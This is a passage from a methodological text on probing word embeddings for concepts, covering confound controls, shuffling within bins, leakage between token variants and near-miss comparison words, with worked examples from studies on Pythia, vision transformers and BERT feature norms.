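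Some concept words will have no good match among the comparison words, and dropping them shortens an already short list. Matching too closely can also fill the comparison group with examples of the concept. If the concept is "abstract quality", many of its words end in "-ness" or "-ity", and comparison words with the same endings will mostly be abstract qualities too.

An alternative is to keep the words and remove the property from their vectors, by subtracting each vector's component along the direction of a probe for that property. This is less reliable because a property can be spread over many directions, and removing one leaves the rest for the concept classifier to use. When MW and JB removed the first-letter direction from tokens' vectors, GPT-J still named the correct first letter for about 94.5% of them.

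### A classifier on the properties alone

One can check the matching by training a classifier, with the same folds, on a few numbers that describe each word, such as its log frequency, its length and whether it is a noun. With ten numbers per word and an intercept, Cover's halfway point is 22 words, so memorisation is hardly a concern with 240 words. On well-matched lists, this classifier should score about 50%. A score of 60% means that the lists still differ, perhaps in a combination of properties that each look balanced when checked separately.

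A linear classifier can miss some differences between the word lists. For example, if all the concept words have five to seven letters and the comparison words are either shorter or longer, the mean lengths may be equal, and a classifier given length as a single number can miss the difference. Giving each length its own yes-or-no variable lets the classifier detect it.

For unmatched lists, subtracting the score of a classifier trained on the measured properties from the score of one trained on the vectors can overstate the evidence for the concept. The vectors may encode a property more accurately than the available measurements do. In the opening example, a classifier that uses the exact frequency gets 69%. If the measured log frequency has a correlation of 0.8 with the true one within each list, a classifier trained on the measurements gets 66%, and the three-point difference comes entirely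 from frequency.

A classifier on ten numbers can score higher than one on 4,096 dimensions even if the vectors encode the concept, because its input contains much less noise. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack the concept.

### Matched random lists and shuffling within bins

The random-word-list baseline is much more informative if each random word comes from the same frequency and length bin as one of the concept words. One then trains the classifier to tell these random words from the original comparison words. If the comparison words are rarer than the concept words, the classifier can use frequency to separate the random words from them too, which raises the baseline score above 50%. The score for the concept words has to be higher than this baseline.

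Shuffling labels within frequency bins does something similar with the original 300 words. If the words are divided by frequency into three bins of 100, the one-standard-deviation difference from the opening example puts about 75, 50 and 25 concept words in the bins. A classifier that uses only the bin can get 75, 50 and 75 words right, or 67% in total. Shuffling within bins doesn't change the number of concept words in each bin, so the shuffled scores can also approach 67%. If they do, the observed 70% is less than one standard deviation above them.

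Wide bins remove only part of the difference in frequency. In the top bin, the concept words are still on average 0.28 standard deviations more frequent than the comparison words. Narrower bins reduce this gap, but the number of bins grows quickly when several properties are combined. Four frequency bands, four length bands, capitalisation and a leading space make 64 bins, with fewer than five words each on average. Many of them will contain only concept words or only comparison words, and shuffling labels within those bins changes nothing.

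Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, give an example of what shuffling within bins can miss. They rendered words as images and asked whether vision models trained without captions place words with related meanings close together. One test used 384 nouns split equally among six categories, such as animals, food and plants. They measured how many of a noun's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own category, then shuffled the category labels 2,000 times within three bins of word length.

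By chance, 16.4% of the neighbours would share the category. In the largest DINOv3 vision model, 30.8% did, more than in any shuffle. But an untrained network, which can't have learned any meanings, reached 18.3% and also passed the test (p = 0.039). It responds to how a word looks, so the categories evidently still differed in some visible way, perhaps in common suffixes or in length within a bin. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore judged the trained models by how far they exceeded the untrained one.

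Gjølbye and colleagues also sorted the words into four clusters by spelling, with equal numbers from each category in every cluster. In a second test, they assigned held-out nouns to the nearest category mean and shuffled labels only among words in the same cluster and length bin. The untrained network then scored 18.2%, close to the 16.7% expected by chance (p = 0.73), while the largest DINOv3 model scored 39.6%. Neither shuffle controlled for frequency, although 152 of the 384 nouns fell below the minimum frequency they had aimed for.

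An untrained network can serve as a baseline for spelling here because it receives an image of the letters. An untrained token embedding matrix contains no information about spelling, so a word test has to control for spelling through matching and shuffling alone.

### Thirty-five WordNet categories in one output matrix

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls to test whether the rows of a real output matrix encode broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. The test is part of a study of how the matrix develops during training in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints.

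They assigned a word to a category if at least 60% of its WordNet senses belonged there, and kept the 35 categories with at least 20 single-token entries. For each category, they trained a logistic regression to separate its tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. They used two-thirds of the rows for training and one-third for testing, and chose C from three values by inner cross-validation. They repeated this at 32 checkpoints.

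In Pythia-160M, whose embedding rows have 768 dimensions, the median balanced accuracy over the 35 categories was 0.499 before training and 0.874 after. Most of the rise came early, and all the categories were clearly above their starting level by step 1,000 of 143,000.

The score before training is a random-embedding baseline, and it leaves open whether the later classifiers recognise categories or merely common, lowercase, whole words. He and colleagues used three controls to address this:

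- A classifier on token properties alone received each token's frequency, length, row norm, leading space and type, such as lowercase word or punctuation. It predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 onward the median score of the real rows was higher.
- Matched random sets replaced a category's tokens with others from the same bins for these properties.
- Within-bin shuffling exchanged labels among tokens in the same bins.

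By step 512, accuracy for 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile for both the matched random sets and the shuffled labels. By step 1,000, this was true of all 35. At the final checkpoint, the median accuracy was 0.272 above the median threshold, so the listed properties explain only a small part of the result.

The evidence for any single category is weaker because He and colleagues drew only 20 random sets and 20 shuffles per category. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, which is far too large to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 35 tests. The 95th percentile of 20 values is also a lenient threshold. With the usual interpolation, it lies just above the second-highest value, so a category without any structure would exceed it about 9% of the time. About three of the 35 categories could beat the shuffled labels by luck, but not 33 or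 35. The smallest categories also had only about seven test tokens, so classifying one token differently changes their balanced accuracy by about seven points.

He and colleagues counted frequencies in a separate set of text rather than in Pythia's training data, so the matching on frequency is approximate. The row norm is measured from the embedding matrix itself. If a category's rows are longer because of what the model has learned about those words, matching on the norm hides part of the effect, which makes the test stricter.

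### Keeping variants of a word together

In the first version of this test, He and colleagues divided tokens between training and test rows without keeping variants of the same word together. "Dog", "dog" and "dog" with a leading space, for example, are three different tokens. This caused leakage, because 1,199 of the 3,249 positive test tokens (37%) had a variant of the same word in the training set.

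They then repeated the test with all variants of a word on the same side of the split. The final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and 34 of the 35 categories still became decodable by step 1,000. The early scores hardly changed. With four other random splits, the typical difference was about four points at the end of training but no more than half a point at steps 256 and 512.

The remaining category, noun.relation, fell to 0.500 at every checkpoint. Its 24 tokens come from only 14 words, and its earlier success had come entirely from variants of the same words. Yet it was among the 35 categories that had beaten both the matched random sets and the within-bin shuffles. Neither control could have detected the leak, because random sets and shuffled labels rarely put several variants of a word in the same category.

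He and colleagues did not rerun any of the three controls with the new split, but compared the new scores with the old thresholds. From step 1,000 onward, 34 categories exceeded both thresholds. The comparison is probably fair, because variants had raised the scores of the random sets and shuffled labels only a little. In the larger Pythia-1B, the categories emerged at about the same time, and keeping variants together lowered the final median by 0.060. But the researchers ran none of the controls on that model, so properties such as frequency might explain more of its scores.

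### When shuffled features seem predictable

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting a property from word vectors doesn't show that the vectors encode it, because the usual methods can also predict random properties.

Herasimchyk and colleagues worked with feature norms, datasets in which people list or rate the properties of things. The McRae norms cover 541 nouns and 2,526 features, with about 13 features per noun. The features of a raven, for example, include being a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The larger Buchanan norms have the same form, and the Binder norms rate about 530 words on 62 scales such as taste and brightness. The researchers trained a regression to predict all of a word's features at once from its vector in BERT's input embeddings, using ten-fold cross-validation.

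For the first two datasets, they compared each word's actual features to the ten features with the highest predicted values. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actual features that are found. For Binder, they used the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings. They also ran the regression with each dataset as its own input, to see how well the method does when the input contains all the information.

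| Dataset and score | Real features | Dataset as its own input | Shuffled features | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, F1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan, F1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder, correlation | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Shuffling kept the number of features per word but assigned the features at random. Surprisingly, the shuffled features still scored 0.10 on McRae, ten times as much as random numbers. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that random features are predictable to some degree.

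Common features alone could explain the F1 of 0.10, even if the vectors contributed nothing. For a noun with 13.4 features, that score corresponds to about 1.2 correct guesses out of ten. A method that ignores the word and always predicts the ten most common features would match it if those features applied to an average of about 63 nouns each. This is possible because a fifth of the McRae features account for about two-thirds of all noun–feature pairs. Random numbers have no common features, which would explain their score of 0.01.

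But this explanation only works if common features stayed common after the shuffle. From the description, Herasimchyk and colleagues seem to have drawn from all features with equal probability. If so, every guess has a 0.5% chance of being right, and no method could have an expected F1 above about 0.005. A score of 0.10 would then point to an error or a leak. Scoring a constant prediction of the ten most common features would have been a useful check.

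A binary concept classifier scored by balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, since a constant answer always gets 50%. The regression's low ceiling doesn't apply to it either. In the McRae norms, 67% of the features belong to a single noun, and no method can learn such a feature while that noun is held out. The regression also had to compress everything into 25 components. A concept classifier predicts only one label, has 120 training examples of each class, and would easily reach 100% if its input contained the label.

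Their experiment with Binder is more relevant. They replaced every rating with a meaningless number, the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. The correlation was 0.71 or 0.73 (the paper reports both), almost the same as the 0.74 for the real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the many tied values make rank correlation a poor measure here. Another likely reason is that the 62 scales fall in nearly the same order for words of similar length, so predicting an average order already works well. The results differed more in the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that the predictions preserved, which was 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the meaningless ones.

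Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always guessing the more common label, but a classifier can still predict a meaningless label if the vectors encode it. For example, a classifier trained to recognise words of more than six letters may do well on held-out words and score higher than every classifier trained on shuffled labels. This result correctly shows that the vectors encode length, and it is misleading only if the label is supposed to stand for something else.

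Another experiment replaced each McRae noun's superordinate categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit and a building, but kept its other features. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Most of a noun's features are not superordinate categories, so averaging over all features hides the drop on the categories themselves. Testing one concept at a time, as He and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

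Herasimchyk and colleagues interpret their regression as exploiting general similarity. A raven's vector lies close to those of other birds, so the regression predicts feathers and wings for it, whether or not the vectors encode feathers specifically. The same problem applies to a concept classifier. If the concept is "has feathers" and the comparison words are pieces of furniture, a classifier that only recognises animals will label every word correctly.

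### Near-miss comparison words

To rule out that the classifier is detecting a broader topic, the comparison list needs words that share the topic but not the concept. For "has feathers", these could be other animals, such as bats, lizards and fish. For anger, they could be words for fear, sadness and disgust, which are also unpleasant emotions.

Near misses should have their own score. If half of the 150 comparison words are near misses and the classifier detects only the topic, it accepts all the concept words and near misses but rejects the 75 unrelated words, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Its balanced accuracy falls to 50% when the near misses are the only comparison words.

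How to interpret errors on near misses also depends on whether the classifier was trained on any. A classifier trained only on unrelated comparison words hasn't been trained to separate anger from fear, so even if it confuses them, the embedding matrix may still contain information that distinguishes them. Testing for that information requires training the classifier on some near misses and testing it on others.

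He and colleagues' WordNet test lacked this kind of comparison. Their property bins did not include part of speech, and the comparison tokens were the whole remaining vocabulary, including names and word fragments. If 30% of those tokens were nouns, a classifier that detected only nouns would still score 85% on the animal category. The result is good evidence that the output matrix organises words into broad classes, but comparing animals with plants, food and tools would better test the animal category.

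Words with similar spellings but different meanings can also help test whether the classifier reads spelling or meaning. Gjølbye and colleagues compiled 150 triples such as "torch", "flashlight" and "touch", where the second word is a synonym of the first and the third differs from the first by one letter. In the largest DINOv3 model, the synonym was closer to the first word in only 17 triples. In the largest of three text models they tested for comparison, it was closer in 124. A concept test whose word list contains "anger" could include "danger" and "hanger" as comparison words.

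A near-miss test is harder to pass even when the matrix encodes the concept, because the two groups of words have more similar embeddings. Failing it is therefore weak evidence that the matrix doesn't encode the concept, unless the same procedure can separate another pair of closely related concepts, such as fear and sadness.
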